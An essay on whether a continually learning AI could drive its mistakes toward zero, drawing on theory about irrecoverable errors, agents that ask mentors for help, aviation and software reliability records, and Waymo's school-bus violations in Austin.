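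An act's effects on the distant future are an extreme case of missing feedback. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany sparing a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. The bandit could not have foreseen this, and no one could check afterwards whether history would have gone better without her, because history cannot be rerun. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), replies that such effects need not trouble decision-makers. There is no more reason to expect them from one choice than from the other, so they cancel out in expectation. She worries more about cases where there are reasons to expect large long-run effects in both directions, as when saving lives also changes the size of later populations.

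Lenman's bandit had bad luck but made no mistake. In Greaves's harder cases, better reasoning might well lead to a better decision, but a learner can't tell from the results whether it did, because even a million years of records would contain only one outcome for each decision and nothing to compare it with.

### No second try

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar thought to catastrophes. *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. People learned to handle epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents by trial and error, since these happened many times and humanity survived. With existential risks, Bostrom writes, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Waiting to see what happens and then limiting the damage can't work, so people have to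 foresee the danger and pay for precautions against something that has never happened.

Bostrom's first man-made example is the 1945 atomic bomb test. Some people feared that the explosion would set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time because people can act only on what they know. The same standard separates mistakes from bad luck. Setting off the bomb without checking for this danger would have been a mistake even though nothing would have gone wrong, and an AI learning from the result would have counted it as a success.

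Whether a mistake is irrecoverable depends on who is learning. A fire that destroys a family bakery ends that bakery's learning, but a chain of 10,000 shops can lose one to a fire and use what it learns to make the rest safer. Bostrom's argument applies when no larger learner is left to learn from the mistake, either because the disaster destroys everything or because every shop runs the same AI and makes the same fatal mistake on the same day.

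### Do survivors underestimate the danger?

A learner that is still running has, by definition, never made a fatal mistake. How much comfort should it take from that?

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that survivors' records make deadly events look rarer than they are. They suppose that a gigantic volcanic eruption has an even chance of happening in a given million years, and that humanity would have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, about 500 would have no eruption, and about 50 of the other 500 would still have people afterwards. Only 50 of the 550 planets with people left to study the rocks, or 1 in 11, would show an eruption, so the true chance is 5.5 times the rate in the survivors' records. This ratio grows without limit as the event becomes deadlier, and they conclude that the past record can't be trusted at all for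 events that would certainly kill everyone.

They expect the effect to matter for hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors and whose frequency people estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. People can avoid the problem by using telescopes and understanding how such events arise, because the number of asteroids in the sky doesn't depend on whether anyone survived the last impact.

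The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* objects that the simple estimate from the record is probably fine, but concedes that the objection may be wrong because so many clever people accept the anthropic shadow argument. Thomas (2024) develops the objection more fully in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He accepts the arithmetic about the planets but says it only shows what record survivors should expect if they already know the true rate. Real survivors know the record and have to infer the rate from it, and their survival is itself evidence that the rate is low.

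Suppose people have survived 22 periods of a million years each and find traces of two eruptions, a frequency of 1 in 11. They compare the hypothesis that the true rate is 1 in 11 per period with the hypothesis that it is 1 in 2.

1. Surviving all 22 periods has a chance of about 15 per cent at the low rate and about 2 in a million at the high rate. This favours the low rate by about 79,000 to 1.
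2. Among survivors, exactly two eruptions are more likely at the high rate, because at the low rate survivors would usually find none. This favours the high rate by about 15 to 1.
3. Together, the evidence favours the low rate by about 5,200 to 1, which is exactly what it would be if the eruptions were harmless coin tosses.

In Thomas's view, people who believe in the shadow look at the second step and neglect the first.

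But survivors could not have found anything else, because nobody can discover in their own past an event that would have prevented their existence. Thomas replies that this doesn't matter, and imagines a Martian who watches Earth from safety. She could have seen life there end, so she should take its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. A person on Earth knows everything she knows about the volcanoes, and Thomas sees no reason why being one observer rather than the other should bear on geology. He expects some philosophers to resist this step, since they disagree about what a person can infer from their own existence.

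I find no flaw in the arithmetic, and Thomas's position suits the optimist, because it lets a long clean record count for something.

A record without fatal mistakes is only weak evidence of safety. After 1,000 years without one, a learner can rule out a constant yearly risk above about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Far smaller yearly risks still add up over long enough periods, and the record can't be used to estimate new dangers.

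Ordinary survivorship bias remains a problem when the AI learns from others. Suppose 1,000 bakeries bought a cheap oven and 100 of them burned down and closed. An AI that surveys the 900 still trading will hear of no serious fires, so it should start from the list of everyone who bought the oven. Thomas makes the same point about people who live to 100. If a researcher seeks out centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are no evidence for the diet, but they would be if the researcher had picked the same people at random when they were young.

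### An agent that must try everything

Even a careful learner may have to take risks to learn. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that guaranteeing a learner will eventually act optimally, though attractive, forces it to take fatal risks.

In their setting, an agent repeatedly acts, observes what happens and receives a reward between 0 and 1, in a world that never restarts. The world can follow any rules whose probabilities a program can compute. The agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every such world, the reward it can expect from then on gets closer and closer to the best that anyone could achieve from its current position. This standard is lenient, because an agent that has wrecked its bakery still meets it if nothing it could do now would help.

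Suppose the AI has run the oven with the safety valve shut three times, with poor results, and never does so again. Now imagine a second world exactly like the real one, except that a fourth attempt would make everything go perfectly from then on. The AI's experience is the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both and never makes the fourth attempt. It therefore misses the perfect future in the second world, which means it isn't asymptotically optimal in every world. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so an asymptotically optimal agent must keep repeating every course of action that a program can specify, in every recognisable situation that keeps coming up.

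If shutting the valve has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the AI each time, the AI has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 459 attempts and zero chance of surviving endless attempts. So, with probability 1, an agent is either destroyed or eventually has no recurring opportunity that carries even a small fixed chance of destroying it. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second position incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world that cannot destroy itself has probably lost much of its power to act.

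The proof assumes that the real world offers no "heaven", a future in which the agent's prospects come arbitrarily close to perfect. An agent already in heaven would have no reason to explore further. The best-known asymptotically optimal agents explore so much that the result holds for them even without this assumption. A weaker guarantee, which requires only that the agent's average shortfall approach zero, leads to nearly the same outcome.

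The word "incapacitated" may be too pessimistic. If the AI's safeguards became so good that even a deliberate attempt to blow up the bakery had a vanishing chance of success, destruction would be inaccessible in the sense of the theorem, and most owners would welcome that. But the proof doesn't establish which outcome comes first, and an agent that keeps trying everything has to survive until the safeguards are in place.

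The other solution is to drop the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent with two options. The first always pays 0.5. The second pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is an even chance that it will never pay. Trying the second option at the start raises the agent's expected reward, with later steps given less weight, from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the chance that the option will ever pay falls to 1 in 103. Another try would then lower the expected reward to 0.46 or less, so the agent stops trying, even though the option might start paying at the next step. AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a list of programs like Solomonoff's, can stop exploring for the same reason.

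That agent may miss a fortune, but it has made no mistake, because its decision was sound given what it knew. So although the theorem rules out a learner that is sure both to discover the best behaviour in every possible world and to stay alive, it leaves open whether a learner could make very few mistakes.

### Asking instead of trying

A child can learn from a parent that bleach is poisonous without drinking it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an AI that can ask a mentor what to do. The AI's overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each decision. The paper defines regret as the mentor's chance of survival minus the AI's. The AI's only feedback is what the mentor would have done, which it sees only when it asks, so it never learns how dangerous a decision was.

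Plaut and colleagues first prove a negative result. For any learner that asks about a share of its decisions that shrinks toward zero, there are worlds in which regret tends to 1, the worst possible value. For example, suppose an oven's readings fall into 10,000 narrow bands, all equally common. In each band, one of two vent settings is perfectly safe, while the other causes an explosion 1 time in 40,000 on average. The mentor knows the safe setting for every band, but knowing it for one band gives no clue about the others. If the AI makes a million decisions and asks about only 1,000 of them, it has to guess in at least 9,000 bands and will choose the wrong setting about 450,000 times. Its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would never have had an accident.

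The way around this is to assume that the mentor follows some rule on a known list, and that the list is not too rich. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough. A finite VC dimension, which is a looser measure of richness, is also enough if an opponent can choose only roughly which cases come up. This looser condition allows a list of rules that say dough collapses at *t* degrees, with one rule for each real number *t*. An opponent with full control over the cases could exploit such a list forever. The mentor's answer for one case must also be nearly as safe in similar cases, with an added risk of at most a fixed number *L* times the distance between the cases.

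The AI keeps weights on the candidate rules and updates them by asking the mentor at random moments, which keeps its disagreements with the mentor rare. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has not taken in a close enough earlier case, which limits the danger of each disagreement. Suppose a single number describes each case, *L* is 1, and the AI makes a million decisions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it disagrees with the mentor about 100 times, and each disagreement adds a risk of at most about 1 in 10,000, so the total added risk is about 1 per cent. As the number of decisions grows, both the total added risk and the share of decisions on which the AI asks tend to zero.

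The guarantee weakens quickly when cases are more complicated. The table gives the shares that the theorem allows, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Numbers needed to describe a case | Share of a million decisions on which the AI asks | Decisions needed before the share falls to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 per cent | 10¹² |
| 5 | 53 per cent | 10⁴⁴ |
| 10 | 72 per cent | 10⁸⁴ |

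These are worst cases, and results in a real kitchen should be better. Even so, a chain making a million decisions a day would need about 2,700 years to make 10¹², and no chain will ever make 10⁸⁴.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result from staying safe to doing the job well. They start with a learner choosing between two doors, one leading to high rewards for ever and the other to low rewards for ever. If it cannot tell the doors apart, it cannot guarantee a good result. Earlier theories assumed that every error was recoverable, gave the learner safety knowledge in advance, or let it ask for help in a world with a limited number of situations. The new paper allows infinitely many situations and no restarts. It proves that, under assumptions like those of the 2024 paper, a learner with a mentor can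 bring both its average regret and its rate of asking for help down to zero.

Both papers guarantee only that the AI will do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor would eventually blow up the bakery, such an AI will too. Plaut and colleagues suggest in the 2024 paper that where nobody can provide an almost perfectly safe mentor, it may be better not to use AI. But Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that does at least as well as its mentor in the long run, and did better in a small simulated test. Mentee lets the mentor do its exploring, and asks for help more often when it expects to learn more.

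A mentor can protect a learner from some dangers that the mentor doesn't recognise. Cohen and colleagues point out that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions because these are complicated and unfamiliar. A baker who has never heard of a particular explosive mixture is unlikely to mix it by accident. But this protection covers only what people normally do. A persistent learner that keeps inventing ovens and recipes for thousands of years will face decisions no mentor has experience with, and it won't be able to rely on its mentor's habits to make them safely.

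### Learning without suffering the error

An AI can also learn about a disaster without having one, most obviously by studying someone else's. In 1785 a lamp ignited flour dust in the air of a baker's warehouse in Turin, and a report on the explosion was published. In 1878 flour dust destroyed the Washburn A Mill in Minneapolis and killed 18 people. An AI that has read about either explosion can learn that flour dust is dangerous without causing an explosion itself, but it has to recognize that the dust can explode in a small modern bakery as it did in a nineteenth-century mill. This way of learning also requires someone else to have had the accident first, and there would be no reports of a disaster that destroyed every possible witness.

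Near misses can reveal dangers that nobody was looking for. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers who wanted to make mice infertile accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice. The virus was harmless to people, but it was a warning about what similar changes might do to smallpox. The dead mice were hard to overlook, but other near misses look like successes. Pieces of foam had struck the space shuttle on many flights before 2003, and because the crews returned safely from those flights, NASA came to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. Then a piece of foam broke a hole in Columbia's wing, and the crew of seven died during re-entry. An AI with perfect records of the earlier strikes could have concluded either that foam was a maintenance problem or that it was a serious danger, depending on whether it considered what a larger piece would do.

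Rehearsing in simulation reveals an accident only if the simulation includes its cause. Flour dust in the air can explode, but if flour is only an ingredient in a simulated bakery, the AI can rehearse a billion mornings without an explosion. A simulation that worked out burning from basic chemistry might produce an explosion its designers never expected, which is an advantage over a checklist, but they would still have had to decide to simulate the dust in the air.

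Theory can rule out a danger before anyone runs the risk. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because, although they had a good theory, they left out a reaction in one form of lithium that they assumed would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

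We can sometimes judge whether an experiment is safe by looking at similar events in nature. Some people have worried that a particle accelerator might create something that destroys the Earth, and the usual reply is that cosmic rays collide at higher energies all the time. Bostrom finds this reassuring but not conclusive, because something other than energy might matter, and an accelerator might combine conditions that never occur together in nature. His list of ways the world could end also includes "something unforeseen".

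The optimist's strongest reply is that some precautions work against dangers nobody has imagined. If the AI keeps a copy of itself in another city, the copy survives a fire, a flood or a dust explosion. Trying each new recipe in one shop before the other 9,999 limits the damage from a poison nobody has heard of, provided the effects show up before the rest of the chain follows. Cohen and colleagues review approaches to safe exploration, including a rule that the agent may take only actions from which it can probably return to where it was. To follow this rule, the AI needs to predict only whether it could get back, not what will go wrong. It could still misjudge that, and a copy in a second city doesn't help if a disaster reaches both, but judging whether it can get back or whether a disaster could reach both cities is much easier than listing every possible disaster.

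## How far have errors fallen where organisations learn from accidents?

No AI has run long enough to test the argument for near-zero mistakes, but airlines, software companies and makers of driverless cars have been learning from their mistakes in a similar way for years. The airline industry can learn even from a crash that kills everyone on board, because the industry survives, keeps the records and can change every other aircraft.

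Accidents are only a rough measure of mistakes, since most mistakes cause no accident and some accidents are bad luck. But nobody has counted the mistakes themselves, so this section relies on accident counts, which people have kept fairly consistently for half a century.

### From one crash to every aircraft

When an airliner crashes, an international treaty called the Chicago Convention requires the country where it crashed to investigate. The aim is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. Investigators recommend changes, and regulators can order airlines to make them.

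In July 1996 a Boeing 747, TWA Flight 800, exploded off Long Island, killing all 230 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had ignited. It never established what ignited the vapour, although a short circuit seemed most likely. Regulators first ordered changes to wiring and pumps to remove possible sources of sparks. In 2008 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also required many passenger jets to have systems that make the vapour less likely to burn, usually by feeding nitrogen-enriched air into the tank. This broad lesson is especially useful because it protects against sparks from causes that nobody has identified. But the rule came 12 years after the accident, and airlines had about nine more years to modify their existing aircraft.

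Learning from accidents often fails much earlier, when countries don't complete the accident report. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that countries had completed only 63 per cent of reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 as the convention requires. The share was 81 per cent in Russia and its neighbours, but 19 per cent in Africa.

An accident can recur before a fix is in place, even when investigators have mostly worked out the cause. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one faulty sensor. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond, and Boeing began to change the software. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the fault wasn't fixed. The aircraft kept flying, and in March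 2019 the same software brought down a second one in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

In other cases the records exist but nobody learns from them. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the NTSB reviewed past data for the area around the airport. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter had come within a nautical mile of each other with less than 400 feet of vertical separation.

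### Half the risk every nine years

Despite these failures, flying has become far safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate a passenger's chance of being killed, in an accident or an attack, on a commercial flight anywhere in the world. MIT's *Study* (2024) gives their figures, and dividing them gives the last column.

| Period | Deaths per boarding | Times safer than the period before |
|---|---|---|
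| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 |

The risk fell 39-fold overall. Between the midpoints of the first and last periods, it halved about every nine years, slightly faster than the "factor of two every decade" that Barnett describes. At the latest rate, someone who took one flight a day would fly for about 37,500 years, on average, before dying in a crash. Barnett notes that the risk keeps falling, although people might expect it to reach a level that can't be reduced further.

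Deaths on scheduled flights rose from 72 in 2023 to 296 in 2024, according to ICAO (2025), the United Nations aviation agency. For 2025 ICAO counted 387 deaths, although fatal accidents fell from ten to four. A single Air India crash at Ahmedabad accounted for 260 of that year's deaths, as the Flight Safety Foundation notes.

One large crash can dominate a year's figures, so it is better to combine several years. ICAO's figures for 2023 to 2025 come to roughly one death per 18 million passengers, which is about what the risk would have been by 2024 if it had kept halving every nine years. The comparison is loose because ICAO also counts crew and people on the ground, but it shows no sign that the trend has broken. The agencies publish each year's figures the following year, so those for 2026 are not yet available.

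IATA's figures are less encouraging. Its *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts the five-year average accident rate at 1.97 per million flights in 2016, 1.26 in 2021 and 1.27 in 2025. The average fatality risk, which counts an accident that kills everyone aboard the same whatever the size of the plane, fell from 0.21 to 0.12 per million flights by 2019 and was 0.12 again in 2025. IATA gives a partial explanation for the flat accident rate. An event can count as an accident if repairs cost more than $1 million, and that threshold hasn't risen with prices since 2005, so milder damage now qualifies. This doesn't explain why the fatality risk was no lower in 2025 than in 2019.

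There are too few crashes to tell whether the fatal accident rate has reached a floor. IATA's rate for 2021 to 2025, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, corresponds to about 31 fatal accidents. If flight numbers stayed the same and the risk kept falling by 7 per cent a year, there should be about 22 in the next five years. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of nine. Five years of data, whether flat or improving, are therefore only weak evidence of whether progress has stopped.

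A single crash affects the estimated risk of flying most in the safest countries. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by safety record. In the two safer groups, 153 passengers died from 2018 to 2022, a risk of about 1 in 80 million per boarding. But 123 of them died in the crash of a China Eastern flight in 2022. Without that crash, the estimate would have been about 1 in 400 million.

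### Lessons or better machines?

Barnett credits technology, training and the work of safety agencies, but the study does not measure how much each contributed. These factors are hard to separate. For example, after an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, Congress required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of other aircraft nearby. That equipment is an improvement in technology that also reflects what the industry learned from Cerritos and earlier collisions.

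In the third group of countries, about 1 in 2.2 million boardings ended in a passenger's death, 36.5 times the rate in the first group and close to the worldwide rate around 2000. Airlines in the third group can buy modern aircraft and read the same accident reports, and Barnett points out that they might in theory catch up faster by applying what others have learned.

They do fly more turboprops, which crash more often than jets. But even among turboprops, IATA members averaged 1.16 accidents per million flights from 2021 to 2025, compared with 3.70 for all airlines. So crew training and aircraft maintenance probably matter a great deal. Money and geography matter too, and rich airlines tend to fly to good airports. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of accidents in 2025, and that rigid obstacles near the runway made several of these more severe. Better machines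 alone can't explain the fall in risk, but I know of no sound basis for estimating what percentage of it is due to learning.

### Faults that appear once in thousands of years

A software company can correct every copy of a program almost at once, so the optimist's argument should apply better to software than to aircraft. Edward Adams of IBM studied what such corrections achieve in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). He used customers' reports about nine IBM products to estimate how often each fault would cause a problem on a single machine. The table shows his estimates for one product, which are typical of the others. The last column is calculated from them.

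| How often one fault causes a problem on one machine | Share of all faults | Share of all problems |
|---|---|---|
| Once in about 1,600 or 5,000 years | 63% | 2% |
| Once in about 160 or 500 years | 28% | 10% |
| Once in about 16 or 50 years | 7% | 22% |
| Once in about 1.6 or 5 years | 2% | 66% |

Correcting the most common 2 per cent of faults would remove two-thirds of the problems, while correcting the rarest 63 per cent would remove only about one in 40. With this kind of long tail, which also produced the *N*/(*eT*) bound, the gains from correcting faults start large and become very small.

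Late corrections can also do harm. Suppose each correction removes a fault that causes a problem on each machine once in 5,000 years, but one correction in 100 introduces a fault that causes a problem once in five years. On average, each correction then prevents 0.0002 problems per machine per year and adds 0.002, ten times as many. Adams concluded that customers should install corrections in advance only for the faults that caused the most trouble, and otherwise wait until they had a problem.

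His advice suits a customer with one machine better than it suits the maker. If 10,000 customers use the program, a fault that occurs on each machine once in 5,000 years causes trouble somewhere about twice a year, and it might be disastrous for one of them. The maker would also learn almost immediately of a new fault that occurs on each machine once in five years. That is why faulty corrections made little difference to Bishop and Bloomfield's long-run bound. Modern tests catch many bad corrections before release, and an AI might catch more.

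A faulty correction can do widespread damage before anyone withdraws it. The security company CrowdStrike used what it learned from attacks on one customer to protect all of them. On 19 July 2024 it sent out an update meant to help its program recognise newly observed methods of attack. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The company then began releasing such updates in stages, so that it could catch a fault before an update reached every customer.

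### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a system has made no serious error for a long time. How low can its owners claim the error rate is?

If errors arrive independently at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is *e*^(−*rn*). This chance drops to 5 per cent when *rn* is about 3. So after *n* hours without an error, the owners can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about

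3/*n*.

This rule also gave the yearly risk of 0.3 per cent for a learner that had survived 1,000 years. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure of a system per billion hours of flight. Under the rule, showing by testing that a system meets this target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine.

A million copies running side by side could do it in 125 days. This is an advantage of software over pilots, provided that the copies don't change during the test and that they meet the conditions they will face later. A test run entirely in summer, for example, will include no ice.

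An AI that keeps learning can't easily meet the first condition, because it keeps changing. If a million copies run continuously and are updated every month, each version collects about 730 million hours of operation. Even with no failures, that only supports a claim that the failure rate is below about four per billion hours. More years of operation don't lower that limit unless the owners can argue that evidence from older versions still applies. They often can for unchanged parts, but they need to know that the new parts don't affect the old ones.

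According to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, someone who starts with no idea of a program's failure rate and then sees it run for *n* hours without failing should give it only about an even chance of running another *n* hours without failing. Ten years without a failure would justify about even odds on ten more, but not much confidence about a century.

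Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examine a way to estimate a very low failure rate without measuring it directly. If three separately written programs each fail once in 1,000 hours and vote on every decision, the majority should hardly ever be wrong, provided that the programs fail independently. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program, and different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Showing that a particular set of programs is independent enough would take about as much testing as measuring the tiny failure rate directly.

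None of this rules out a very low error rate. Designers can prove some properties of a program mathematically, and a simple program can be almost perfect even if nobody has watched it run for 340,000 years. But both papers give little hope of confirming such a rate from experience alone, and the learning argument relies on experience.

### Waymo and the school buses in Austin

Driverless cars combine features of the two earlier cases. They share the road with people, as aircraft share the sky, and their makers can correct a whole fleet in days. Brad Templeton claims that a corrected mistake generally never comes back. One of the best documented tests of that claim involves Waymo's driverless taxis and school buses in Austin, Texas.

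Texas drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and stay stopped until children have finished getting on or off. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the cars already had a rule against getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the way. An intended improvement in one part of the software had made a sensible rule in another part dangerous.

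Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then drove past the bus. Its monitoring detected the event, but nobody yet saw the pattern. On 17 October NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports about a car in Georgia. By the end of the month Waymo's engineers had found the fault and written a correction, which reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo corrected the last car eight weeks after the first known case, whereas the nitrogen rule for fuel tanks took 12 years.

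The Austin school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo taxis for illegally passing school buses. Its letter to Waymo described one in which a student was still in the road. According to The Robot Report, five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop running its taxis while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused, saying its corrections were sufficient.

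In December Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles. The recall didn't change how they drove, because they all already had the new software. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November.

But by late January 2026 Waymo cars had illegally passed at least four more Austin school buses, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, and the NTSB had opened its own investigation. The violations had probably become less frequent. The first 19 came in about the first three months of the school year and the next four or so in the following two months, although those included the Christmas holidays.

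#### The wrong answer from Michigan

One of the later cases had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came towards a school bus that was loading children on East Oltorf Street. It was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars then drove past the bus in the other direction. The taxi sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car went past, and the assistant answered "No". The taxi drove on with the bus's stop arms still out, and the car behind followed it. Human drivers were at the wheel of five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning.

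The taxi requested help when it was unsure, as Plaut and colleagues recommend, but this time the assistant's answer was wrong. *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, treats the cause as settled, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It still has to explain why the assistant gave that answer and why the taxi needed help.

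On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the November correction had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

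The monthly rate of incidents could have fallen even though most came after the correction, because the fault was on the road for only about two months beforehand and the cars had been driving for almost a year since. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the eight school months that followed, the rate would have fallen from ten a month to about four. Waymo's claim is weaker than it sounds, since a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. As of mid-November 2026, neither agency had published a finding on why the violations continued.

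The cars with the August 2025 fault detected the bus but chose the wrong action, so by Templeton's account the fault should have been among the easier ones to remove for good. Perhaps it was removed. The taxi in January seems to have had a different problem, uncertainty about whether the bus's signals were on. Waymo may therefore never have repeated the exact mistake it corrected, although the danger to a child crossing the road was the same.

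### Is Waymo safer than human drivers?

Waymo's defenders say the school bus incidents are a rare exception in a very good record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, compares the crash rates of the company's driverless cars up to January 2025 with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injuries. Waymo has since claimed 95 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child*.

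Waymo employees also wrote the peer-reviewed study. They had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, and Waymo cars were in so few serious crashes that the second figure is quite uncertain. Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, dealt with part of this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims with those for new cars that have the latest driver-assistance features. Waymo still had about 90 per cent fewer injury claims.

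Deaths are much harder to compare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the 3/*n* rule to American roads, where about one person dies for every 90 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. The 56.7 million miles in Waymo's study are about a fifth of that.

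Koopman raises the objection most relevant to a learning system in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*. If the school bus violations were new in autumn 2025, he argues, then the earlier safe miles were driven with different software and did not predict how the new version would behave. If they were old, Waymo had either missed them or left them alone until the public complained. He also estimates very roughly that Waymo's cars broke the school bus rules perhaps ten times as often as human drivers. Waymo says that it does better than humans around school buses, and points out that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year. But that total is of little use for comparison unless we know how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus.

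A reader of Koopman's essay asks whether it would be worth accepting cars that are worse in a few rare situations if they save many lives overall. I think it would be, if those were the only two choices. But Waymo could have kept nearly all of the benefit while staying away from school buses for a few hours a day.

The crash studies also don't show whether Waymo is getting better. An earlier paper by Kusano and colleagues covered 7.1 million miles up to October 2023 and found about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The 2025 study covered eight times the distance and found about the same reduction. Learning may have slowed, or lessons from familiar streets may have offset the difficulty of new cities and busier roads. New kinds of error have kept appearing. In May 2026 the company filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) because its cars might slow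 down but not stop for a flooded lane on a fast road. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles that might drive into construction zones on freeways.

A crash isn't always evidence of a mistake. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a girl who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near her school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that an attentive human driver, according to the company's model, would have hit her at about 14. If those figures are right, the car reacted well once she appeared. It may still have made a mistake before then, and NHTSA is asking whether it should have been driving more slowly outside a school at drop-off time.

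### The same mistakes, less often

Of the claims that a learning AI might stop making mistakes, this evidence best supports the one about error rates. Airlines cut the risk of death 39-fold in about half a century, and there is no clear sign of a limit to how low it can go. But the lower the rate, the longer it takes to tell whether it is still falling, so it could reach a limit decades before anyone could show that it had.

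The evidence gives much less support to the claim about repeats. ICAO's five priority categories are loss of control, flying a working aircraft into the ground, mid-air collisions, running off a runway, and unexpected aircraft, vehicles or people on a runway. Pilots and regulators have known about all five for generations, yet these categories still accounted for more than half of fatal accidents in 2025. The industry has removed many particular causes, such as one design of sensor or one confusing instruction, but other causes still produce the same kinds of crash, though less often.

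## Do today's AI systems make fewer mistakes as they gain experience?

New AI models usually make fewer mistakes than the ones they replace, but not because the old models kept learning while in use. A developer trains a model, stops changing it, releases it, and then releases a better one some months later. If the bakery chain installed a new model every spring, it would see fewer mistakes over time even if no model learned anything after it was installed. A persistent learner has to improve while people are using it, and the evidence that today's systems can do this is much more mixed.

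### Better models

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five.

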